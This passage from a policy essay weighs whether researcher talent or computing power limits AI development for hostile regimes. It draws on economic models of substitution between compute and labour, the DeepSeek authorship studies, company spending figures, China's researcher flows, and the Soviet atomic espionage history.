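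Their objection about money is out of date. They wrote, correctly at the time, that no AI project was anywhere near "Manhattan-like numbers". A year later, Levin and Maas calculated that an AI project taking the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $80 billion a year, and thought only a few of the richest governments could afford one. Amazon alone now spends more than twice that a year on capital investment.

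AI spending is split among several companies that compete for the same researchers and chips, and many of the chips run models for paying customers instead of training new ones. Total spending therefore exaggerates how much the AI industry resembles the Manhattan Project. A dictatorship could combine its companies by force, and Martin and Halina mention China's policy of joining civilian and military research as a possible step toward this. Such a merger would make the analogy more accurate, but it might not produce better AI, since China's companies have come close to the frontier by competing.

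The objection about scientific understanding is still partly right, because nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the nuclear physics of 1942. Martin and Halina concluded that a crash programme would be a risky investment, but larger training runs have since shown that persistent engineering work can advance AI before the science is finished.

Martin and Halina are also right that AI has no equivalent of the Trinity test in July 1945, which showed everyone present that the plutonium bomb worked. People still disagree about what would count as general intelligence. The lack of such a test matters less for misuse than for the race to build a general system, because a regime doesn't need general intelligence to do great harm. They accept that narrower tasks such as facial recognition and missile guidance usually have clear tests of success.

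They suggest comparing AI with the electrical grid instead. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people argued about who should control it, and its effects were large but spread out. If AI develops like that, looking for the few scientists who make an evil regime dangerous is probably a mistake, because no small group would be as important as the implosion experts were. The grid is a good model for how AI spreads through an economy but a worse one for frontier development, where a few companies do most of the work and a single new method can change what everyone else does.

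Martin and Halina do accept one similarity, that the scientists who built the bomb had little control over its use. A group of physicists in Chicago warned in the Franck Report that using the bomb would start an arms race. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 others on the project petitioned President Truman not to use it without first telling Japan the full terms of surrender and giving it a chance to accept them. The petition went through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it, and it never reached Truman. Groves fired many of the signers.

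## What it means to call talent a bottleneck

Wartime Britain had the theorists for an atomic bomb but not the industry to build one. Whether talent was "the bottleneck" there depends on what the phrase means. People use it for four different claims, about weapons then and AI now:

1. Talent is necessary, so a programme without able researchers gets nowhere.
2. Talent is scarce, so the programme can't easily get more of it.
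3. More talent would raise output more than more of anything else.
4. Denying talent would stop the programme.

A state can need AI researchers without being short of them, as when it has 5,000 able researchers but only enough chips for 500 of them to run experiments. Talent can also be scarce without being the main thing holding a program back. Physicists were scarce in wartime Britain, but another 50 of them would not have given it the plants it needed to enrich uranium. Talent is the bottleneck if a regime has warehouses full of chips and only a few dozen people who can use them well, because more researchers would then help it more than more chips. Even so, if half of those people left, the rest could still train models with published methods and finish a year or two late.

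If talent is necessary, removing every researcher would stop any programme. Visas and job offers won't attract everyone, though, so the practical question is what happens when a regime loses the share of researchers that outsiders could plausibly attract. The argument about evil regimes requires only that adding talent would raise output more than adding any other input, but a policy of luring their scientists away also requires that talent be hard to replace.

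### Trading researchers against chips

To find out whether more researchers would help more than more chips, one has to know how well each can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for this, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and ρ is σ rewritten to fit the formula.

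When σ is near 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, so the scarcer one limits output. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and doubling a given input multiplies output by the same factor however little there is of the other. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

A regime with a tenth of its rival's compute and twice as many researchers has K = 0.1 and L = 2, counting the rival's compute, labour and research effort as 1 each. If σ is 2.58, then ρ is about 0.612. Raising 0.1 and 2 to that power gives 0.244 and 1.529. With γ at 0.5, these average 0.886, and raising the average to the power 1/0.612 gives 0.82, so the regime manages 82% of its rival's research effort. The table shows the results for other values of σ and for a regime that gains or loses resources.

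| σ | Regime's effort, as a share of its rival's | With its researchers doubled | With its compute doubled | After losing half its researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 63% | 63% | 32% |
| 2.58 | 82% | 152% | 92% | 46% |

If σ is near 0, this regime could double its researchers or lose half of them with no effect, so talent is not its bottleneck. If σ is 2.58, doubling them would put it well ahead of a rival with ten times its compute, while losing half would leave it with 46% of the rival's effort, a serious setback but not enough to stop the programme.

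Even a σ slightly below 1 makes a large difference. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2, which means σ is about 0.83. Output then has a ceiling for any fixed amount of compute, however much labour is added. With γ still at 0.5, a regime with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about 81 times as many researchers as its rival to match the rival's output. It would need 10 times as many at σ = 1 and only 2.5 times as many at σ = 2.58.

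### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. σ is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in relative prices.

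The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. The other specification gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more compute.

The two estimates differ because they use different inputs. The baseline uses raw compute, which became cheaper. The alternative uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model. Those experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than the price of computing fell. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that the input was replacing something else if it was getting cheaper, but that companies couldn't do without it if it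 was getting more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the baseline and the alternative. The baseline has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The alternative depends on a very rough assumption. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

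The other data are rough too. Headcounts include operations and product staff, some wages come from job postings and websites such as Glassdoor, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. The baseline also changes with the data and method. It falls to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The regime in the example would reach 64% of its rival's effort at 1.49 and 39% at 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but a shortage of chips puts a ceiling on effort when the value is below 1, as 0.89 is.

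Both economists later joined a larger group that called these findings inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. Because this would be expensive, the paper also suggests using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

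A company's budget can be used to estimate how much each input limits its research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently at market prices, an input's share of the research budget equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. If staff take 30% of the budget, 1% more staff adds 0.3% to research effort. An efficient company would get the same benefit from its next dollar whichever input it bought, so an input can stand out as a bottleneck only when we compare equal percentage increases rather than equal increases in spending. This method fails for a regime under export controls because it can't buy all the chips it wants at the market price, so its spending on chips understates how much additional chips would help.

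*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, because this is plausible and simplifies the model. The assumption is reasonable for exploring what would happen if compute grew more slowly, but it isn't evidence that researchers don't matter.

The formula may be the wrong tool. At σ = 2.58, it implies, absurdly, that a regime with twice its rival's researchers but no computers would manage 64% of the rival's research effort. An estimate of σ is therefore informative only about mixes of people and chips similar to those companies have tried. The formula also describes a single moment, so it leaves out how ideas accumulate and make later work more productive. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes this objection and quotes the economist Peter Pedroni as agreeing "completely" that the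 function is not appropriate.

Still, research effort can be converted into a rough delay. In their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that, in the long run, efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. If the regime and its rival both expand their research at the same steady rate and no ideas pass between them, a regime with 10% of its rival's effort would have algorithms about two years behind. At 45% it would be about nine months behind, and at 82% about two months. Leaks would shorten these delays, but less training compute would put the regime's models further behind.

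### What a headcount leaves out

These calculations treat all researchers as equal, but the worry is about brilliant scientists. If a few people account for most of the progress, a regime with 20,000 competent engineers might be less dangerous than one with 2,000 engineers and ten of those people.

Wei's *AI research is a max-performance domain* argues that a researcher can be world-class by being very good at only one part of the job. Someone who invents a new way of building AI can be a terrible speaker and know nothing about office politics. Wei knows a top AI researcher who probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview. These are anecdotes from an insider, but Waldinger found that German departments suffered much more from losing a star than from losing an average scientist, which supports the idea that scientists' productivity is very unequal.

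The high pay of top AI researchers also suggests that talent is a bottleneck, but it may exaggerate how much better they are than their peers. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid earn more than $30 million a year, compared with around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. But it argues that small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches an enormous market and several slightly worse people can't do the same job together. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by only 0.12 seconds, but he is far better known than the runner-up. Both conditions hold in AI. Companies also pay for what top researchers know about expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, so a regime that hired one of these researchers might gain more from those secrets than from the person's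 future ideas.

Even a modest difference in researchers' quality can be hard to make up for by hiring more people. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights. A shortage of chips may therefore make additional ordinary researchers less useful and exceptional ones more useful. This matters for a regime under export controls, and it is the best argument for worrying about brilliant scientists in particular.

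AI researchers call this skill "research taste". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines it as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It treats taste separately from coding, which matters less and less once a shortage of compute limits experiments. Its creators acknowledge that many of the model's numbers are intuitive guesses.

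*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill by how much compute it saves. On this measure, someone who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time has twice the expert's taste. The study recruited 24 experts for eight research tasks, such as choosing training data, and allowed 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. An AI system wrote all the code, so attempts differed only in the quality of the experiments and the conclusions. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

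When OpenAI's older model o1 designed the experiments, it used its full 40 hours to reach a score that the best experts could match with about 7% of the compute. The best recent model needed less compute than the experts. Taste can evidently replace a lot of compute when the alternative is a weak experimenter. It is less clear that the best human researchers have such an advantage over other good ones, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models only with the best human attempt at each task. A regime with a tenth of its rival's chips would need researchers who got ten times as much out of every experiment to make up the difference through taste alone.

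The test also leaves out the choice of problem, which may be where exceptional people differ most from others. Of the experts' final entries, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted the settings of an existing method, 8% changed a method's structure, and none introduced a new component.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the innovations it covers made training language models 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. Switching to the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, contributed a factor of 352, and balancing model size better against the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a handful of people could in principle have been responsible for most of it.

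That conclusion would be premature. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on very small models and extrapolated the results to much larger ones. An essay published by Epoch AI argues that much of the progress may instead come from better data, which companies have improved with a lot of money and ordinary labour. The transformer's advantage also grew with compute, from about 6 times at a small scale to 26 times with 30 times as much compute, so a brilliant idea like this is most useful to whoever has the most chips. Google published the transformer, so any regime could use it without employing its inventors.

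Researchers who make great discoveries also aren't necessarily more able than their peers. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a major breakthrough this year. On average, one of them will succeed and look like a genius, but a regime would gain no more by hiring that person than by hiring any of the others. Waldinger's results suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation, since departments that lost stars went on to produce less. Researchers probably differ a good deal in ability, but by much less than their pay or most famous results suggest.

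### The frontier and the dangerous level

A regime may not need the best AI in the world to do great harm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure improvements in algorithms: how much more capable a model becomes with the same training compute, and how much less compute it takes to reach the same capability. The first matters to a regime trying to reach the frontier, and the second matters to one that wants a system that is dangerous even if it is behind the frontier.

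The compute needed for a given capability is falling fast. The essay from Epoch AI gives a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Suppose an American company trains the first model that can do a particular kind of serious damage, and a regime has a tenth as much compute for training. At the central guess, the regime could train an equivalent model a year later. It would have to wait about seven months if the rate were fiftyfold, or a little over three years if it were twofold.

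During that wait, the regime's researchers would need to learn the better methods from publications, spies or former employees of other companies, and make them work on the regime's own chips. This takes competent engineers but probably few brilliant ones, because others have already invented the methods. The wait could be longer for a regime with little compute, because some of the measured gains appear only in very large training runs. Others come from distillation, which requires access to a stronger model.

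How much brilliant scientists matter depends on whether the level of AI capability needed to do harm keeps rising. If defenders use newer AI to repair their software, a model that can break into most banks today may be nearly useless against them in two years, so an attacker has to stay close to the frontier. A government that wants to search its own citizens' messages for signs of disloyalty faces much weaker opposition. Once it has a model that does this well enough, it can keep using that model even if foreign ones become far better.

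## Whether talent limits AI development today

Economists' estimates of how well researchers can substitute for chips vary too widely to show whether a lack of researchers or a lack of chips limits AI development today. Researchers' accounts of what they lack and companies' choices about what to buy are more direct evidence.

### What researchers said in 2022

In the only large survey on the question, AI researchers in the United States complained more about a shortage of talent than about a shortage of compute. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, ran the survey in mid-2022, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey drew on a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or worked on AI in industry. Of these, 410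 completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked at universities and 29% in industry.

Ninety percent of respondents said "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

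The ratings show only that researchers consider talent necessary, and they were largely rating their own skill. The answers about budgets are better evidence of a bottleneck because respondents had to choose what would help them most next.

But few of the respondents were building anything like a frontier model. Fewer than one in 50 people on the list replied, and they did so months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and companies began spending tens of billions of dollars on chips. Even in 2022, according to CSET's summary, the respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it. Gelles and colleagues concede that compute was already holding back progress on large general-purpose models. They say this affected only a small minority of researchers, but that minority builds the systems that people fear an evil regime would use. The survey is therefore good evidence that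 talent limited most American AI research in 2022, but poor evidence about frontier development. It is even weaker evidence about China, where companies can't buy all the chips they want.

More recent testimony is scarce. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called human time "a very key constraint on progress" and expected it to stop being one once AI could do the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that the extent to which compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established". Its guess is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide do research relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough for a shortage to be plausible.

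### What researchers' pay shows

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. The offer was exceptional even among the best-paid researchers, who earn more than $30 million a year by Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China.

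No company would pay this much if it could easily find equally good people for less, so talent is evidently scarce. But the high salaries don't show that talent is a tighter bottleneck than compute, because they are partly a result of the huge spending on chips. A researcher is worth more to a company that has more compute. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter of 2026, so a researcher who found a way to do the same work with 1% less compute would save it about $400 million a year. The same discovery would have saved the Chinese company MiniMax about $2.4 million a year at its 2025 rate of spending.

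Meta's $250 million offer to Deitke was also small next to the cost of chips. It would have paid for less than two and a half days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### DeepSeek's researchers

People who consider talent the most important factor often cite DeepSeek. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of the training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But DeepSeek had more money than people first thought. The reported price of $6 million for the model underlying R1 covered only the final training run, and experts put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars, according to *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025).

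Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records where each author worked, to trace the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update, published with the Hoover Institution and Stanford's institute for AI, covered seven papers and 356 authors. They found affiliations for 271 authors, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

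The first figure shows that China can train enough able people at home to staff a company near the frontier. Other countries could not have cut off this supply by refusing student visas. Foreign training still seems to have helped, because only 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors who had spent time at an American institution were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

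The second figure is much less informative than it looks. Everyone in the sample had written a paper for a Chinese company, so it is unsurprising that most of them live in China. A study of Chinese-born authors at OpenAI would likewise find most of them in California. To measure how many Chinese researchers return from abroad, a study would have to start with everyone who left.

The records also appear to contain errors. The 2025 study lists DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes confused an engineer with someone else with the same name. Some of the authors also weren't researchers. DeepSeek listed 148 of its V3 paper's 197 authors under research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or worked in business and compliance.

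About 150 technical staff were therefore enough to build a model near the frontier at the end of 2024. That is very few for a country of 1.4 billion people, and a much smaller country could probably find as many. But Zegart and Johnston studied only the people, so their work doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have gained more from another 150 engineers or from twice as many chips.

### Can a poorer laboratory out-think a richer one?

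In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether an AI company could make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute. Several Chinese companies are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with less compute can try to invent better methods, copy other people's, or train its models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). But a method closes the gap only if it helps that company more than its rivals. If a company and its rival both become twice as efficient, the rival still has ten times as much effective compute.

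#### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to make models more efficient. DeepSeek's researchers did so with a design that reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and with a method of training by trial and error that uses less computing power. Poorer companies may also take more risks. A failed training run that is ten times as large costs ten times as much, so the richest companies may prefer methods they know will work.

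Richer companies can test more ideas and offer the best researchers more money. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including the transformer, the discovery that models improve predictably with more compute, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It therefore expects richer companies, if anything, to innovate faster.

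This historical argument is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI and Google had both excellent researchers and plenty of chips, and the list of discoveries doesn't show which mattered more. The largest model in Google's transformer paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. Epoch AI acknowledges that the inventors may not have needed much compute to come up with these ideas. Still, the ideas came from these companies even though far more researchers worked elsewhere, which gives the argument some support.

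#### Copying other people's methods

Other teams can copy an AI advance within months. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, stunned biologists in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outlines of its design had built a system that scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold's 90%. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, and some used several times less training compute.

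Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the rival moved on. Companies on both sides can also learn from each other, especially since many Chinese companies publish their methods and models. Even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai have had to spend heavily on experiments to find out what works.

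Epoch AI thinks that distillation helps poorer companies most, and guesses that it could make a tenfold gap several times smaller. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that poorer ones probably can't make up the whole difference. It acknowledges that its evidence is limited. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this conclusion, although one of the richest companies made the last one.

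### What Chinese executives say

Some people well placed to judge China's position agree. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) warned that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives blamed limited computing capacity and American export controls, and that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large as China's. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, but he named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle.

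These executives may have had a reason to exaggerate. Beijing was deciding whether to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, and Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suggestion that the executives were lobbying for permission. If so, they would have been inclined to blame a lack of chips rather than their own staff.

But the executives also had reasons to sound confident. Zhipu had just gone public in Hong Kong, and telling new shareholders that the company may be falling further behind could lower its share price. Even if the executives exaggerated how far behind they were in order to lobby for chips, they would hardly have lobbied for chips they didn't need. Their statements are therefore decent evidence that compute was their tightest constraint, but weaker evidence about how long they will take to catch up.

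Six months later, the shortage of compute seemed less urgent. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports on China's main AI conference, held in Shanghai in July. Alvin Graylin, who spoke to many people in the industry there, calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Practitioners told him that chips from Huawei, China's main supplier, were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Companies therefore still trained their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia hardware that they used through partners abroad. Washington moved to stop this arrangement in November.

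Graylin also reports that Chinese engineers have to spend a lot of time adapting models to domestic chips. A chip shortage therefore makes talent scarcer too, because engineers rewriting software for Huawei's hardware can't spend that time improving the models. If a Chinese manager complains about not having enough good engineers, the chip shortage may be part of the cause.

### What the companies buy

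Company accounts show how much AI companies spend on people and on chips. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures from press reports on Anthropic and from documents MiniMax and Z.ai published when they sold shares. Anthropic's 2026 figure comes from its filing for a share sale, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| Company and period | Total expenses | Compute | Staff |
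|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 70% | At most 30% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 53% | At most 47% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $314 million | 57% | 15% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 62% | 23% |

Anthropic's total spending for 2026 is its revenue of $16.3 billion plus its operating loss of $0.7 billion. Staff costs are only part of the 47% that doesn't go to compute, so their share is probably well below that. The fall in compute's share since 2025 may be partly an accounting difference, because the 2025 figures rest on the company's own projections as reported in the press. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

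Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that can be used to roughly compare the benefits of more staff and more compute. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, an input's share of that budget shows how much 1% more of that input would help. Staff made up 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research compute, and 28% of Z.ai's. By this rule, 1% more staff would have raised their research effort by 0.25–0.28%, while 1% more compute would have raised it by 0.72–0.75%, nearly three times as much.

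The true difference may be larger, because the staff figures include salespeople and managers, who do no research, and because under export controls a company's spending on chips understates how much additional chips would help. But wages may understate what Chinese researchers contribute, since many of them can't easily take a job in San Francisco at twice the pay. Tighter exit controls could make wages an even less accurate measure. Still, only a very large error in the wages would reverse the result, and there is no sign of one.

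### Where the researchers work

China has gained top researchers quickly without overtaking the United States in AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) examined more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. Stanford's AI Index still ranks the United States first in AI talent, so the ranking depends on which people are counted.

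China gained about equally by producing more top researchers and by keeping more of them. The study defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 57% of the total in 2025, up from 46% in 2022. Over the same period, the share of them who worked in China rose from 57% to 69%, while the United States kept 89% of its own in 2025. China still had a net loss of 1,729 researchers in the sample, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145.

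China has had little success in recruiting foreigners, although over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Press reports in October highlighted that 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees work in the United States for every one with an American first degree who works in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. It doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return, because it leaves out anyone who took a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate at Stanford and then went home.

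The figures may also be out of date. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes that many of these researchers chose to study or work in America years ago, before the recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

If the number of top researchers decided which country led in AI, China should be ahead by now, or about to take the lead. That it isn't suggests the number of researchers doesn't decide this, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Most NeurIPS authors don't build frontier models, and a young researcher's best work may come years after a first conference paper. China's best models have also moved much closer to America's on one popular ranking since 2023, and the growth in talent may help explain why.

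### Who enters and who leads

The evidence seems to suggest that talent determines who can enter the field and compute determines who leads it, but both parts of this claim need correcting. It is roughly right about China, which had the researchers to build good models but has lacked the chips to build the best ones.

A country needs more than talented researchers to develop frontier AI. South Korea keeps 77% of its top AI researchers, and its university KAIST ranks third in the world for producing them, but no South Korean company is near the frontier. A country also needs a supply of chips and companies or a government willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

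The company with the most compute does not always have the best models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic almost certainly had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet Justin Lin named both as the companies to beat. Compute seems to determine which companies can compete for the lead, and the quality of their researchers and managers helps determine which of them gets it.

Researchers also affect how far behind the followers are. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, was 6–7 months behind the best closed models. This is only one skill, and China's best models may be closer because some Chinese companies keep their strongest ones closed. A company with a tenth of its rival's research effort would be about two years behind if no ideas passed between them. Z.ai's gap is much smaller, and good engineers, copying and the use of other models'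 outputs presumably all help explain why.

Talent, then, is probably not the key bottleneck for China today. More chips would help its companies more than a similar percentage increase in researchers. But its researchers still make it more capable, because they get more out of the chips it has and can quickly put foreign ideas to use. They would matter more if the United States lifted its export controls or Huawei caught up with Nvidia, since Chinese companies would then have more chips than their current staff could use well.

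### Smaller dictatorships

North Korea and Russia are easier to call evil regimes than China is, but neither is likely to build a frontier model, however brilliant its scientists. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. North Korea's entire annual output is roughly $30 billion, according to outside estimates.

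Another hundred first-rate AI researchers would make almost no difference to North Korea's chance of reaching the frontier, because the country would struggle to build the data centres it needs. A large one, drawing one gigawatt of power, costs about $38 billion to build and equip. North Korean hackers' largest known theft, about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, would cover about 4% of that. North Korea would also have to smuggle in the chips and find enough electricity despite chronic blackouts.

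Russia is a harder case because it has a strong tradition in mathematics and programming, an economy many times larger than North Korea's, and companies such as Sber and Yandex that train their own language models. But it has also driven talent away. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of its IT workforce, had left the country that year. Western governments have banned sales of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine, so its companies must rely on smuggling, foreign data centres and whatever China will sell them.

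Russia has enough money to build a model a step or two below the best. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, which Russia could easily afford, and DeepSeek needed only about 150 technical staff for V3. At this level, talent could be a bottleneck for Russia, because losing a few dozen of its best people might leave it with nobody who could run a large training job well. Offering visas to Russian AI engineers is therefore more likely to limit what Russia can build than the same policy is to stop China.

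The case for recruiting those engineers depends on Russia needing to build its own model. GLM-5.3 is free to download, and a government that can run it doesn't need 150 people who can train a model.

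## How a regime could do without first-rate talent

A regime could become dangerous without employing brilliant scientists. It could download a good model instead of hiring the people who made it, or use AI to do research so that it needs fewer people to make the next model. Copying is easier to judge than automated research because governments have long copied each other's weapons.

### What spies gave Stalin

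John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. According to Ord, the Soviets therefore had the main British findings about as early as American physicists did. By March 1943 spies had told them that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would make plutonium, which would work in a bomb. In autumn 1945 David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, described the shaped explosives in the implosion bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, gave a very detailed account of the design. By one Soviet estimate, the Soviets obtained 10,000 typed pages of atomic papers in total.

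Historians often estimate that all this saved the Soviets one to two years. Richard Rhodes, the historian on whom Ord mostly relies, says two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in 1943 instead of August 1945, when the Americans published an official report on the project. If Rhodes is right, knowing which route to take helped the Soviets more than the drawings of the bomb did. The bombing of Hiroshima later showed everyone that a bomb was feasible, which Ord counts among the most important secrets because governments hesitate to spend a fortune on something that may never work.

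The Soviets needed good physicists to make use of what they stole, and even of what was public. American scientists had openly published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but Soviet physicists found the article only three years later, after spies had drawn their attention to plutonium. They also compared two editions of the American report sentence by sentence and noticed that the later one omitted a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. They inferred from the deletion that the problem was important, but only someone who understood reactors could have seen why.

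Even with the stolen papers, the Soviets had to find and purify uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium themselves. Their first experimental reactor started in December 1946 and their first production reactor in June 1948. They also couldn't fully trust the papers, so physicists repeated measurements and calculations, often without knowing that spies had already supplied the answers. The bomb they tested in August 1949 closely followed the American plutonium design. Soviet physicists were also working on a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but the leadership wanted the proven one first.

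Espionage sped up the work of a country that already had excellent physicists, so the case is weak evidence of what a country without them could have done with the same 10,000 pages.

### Downloading and stealing models

A regime can often get a finished AI model without spies, because some companies let anyone download theirs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open releases since 2024 were two to six months behind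 when they came out.

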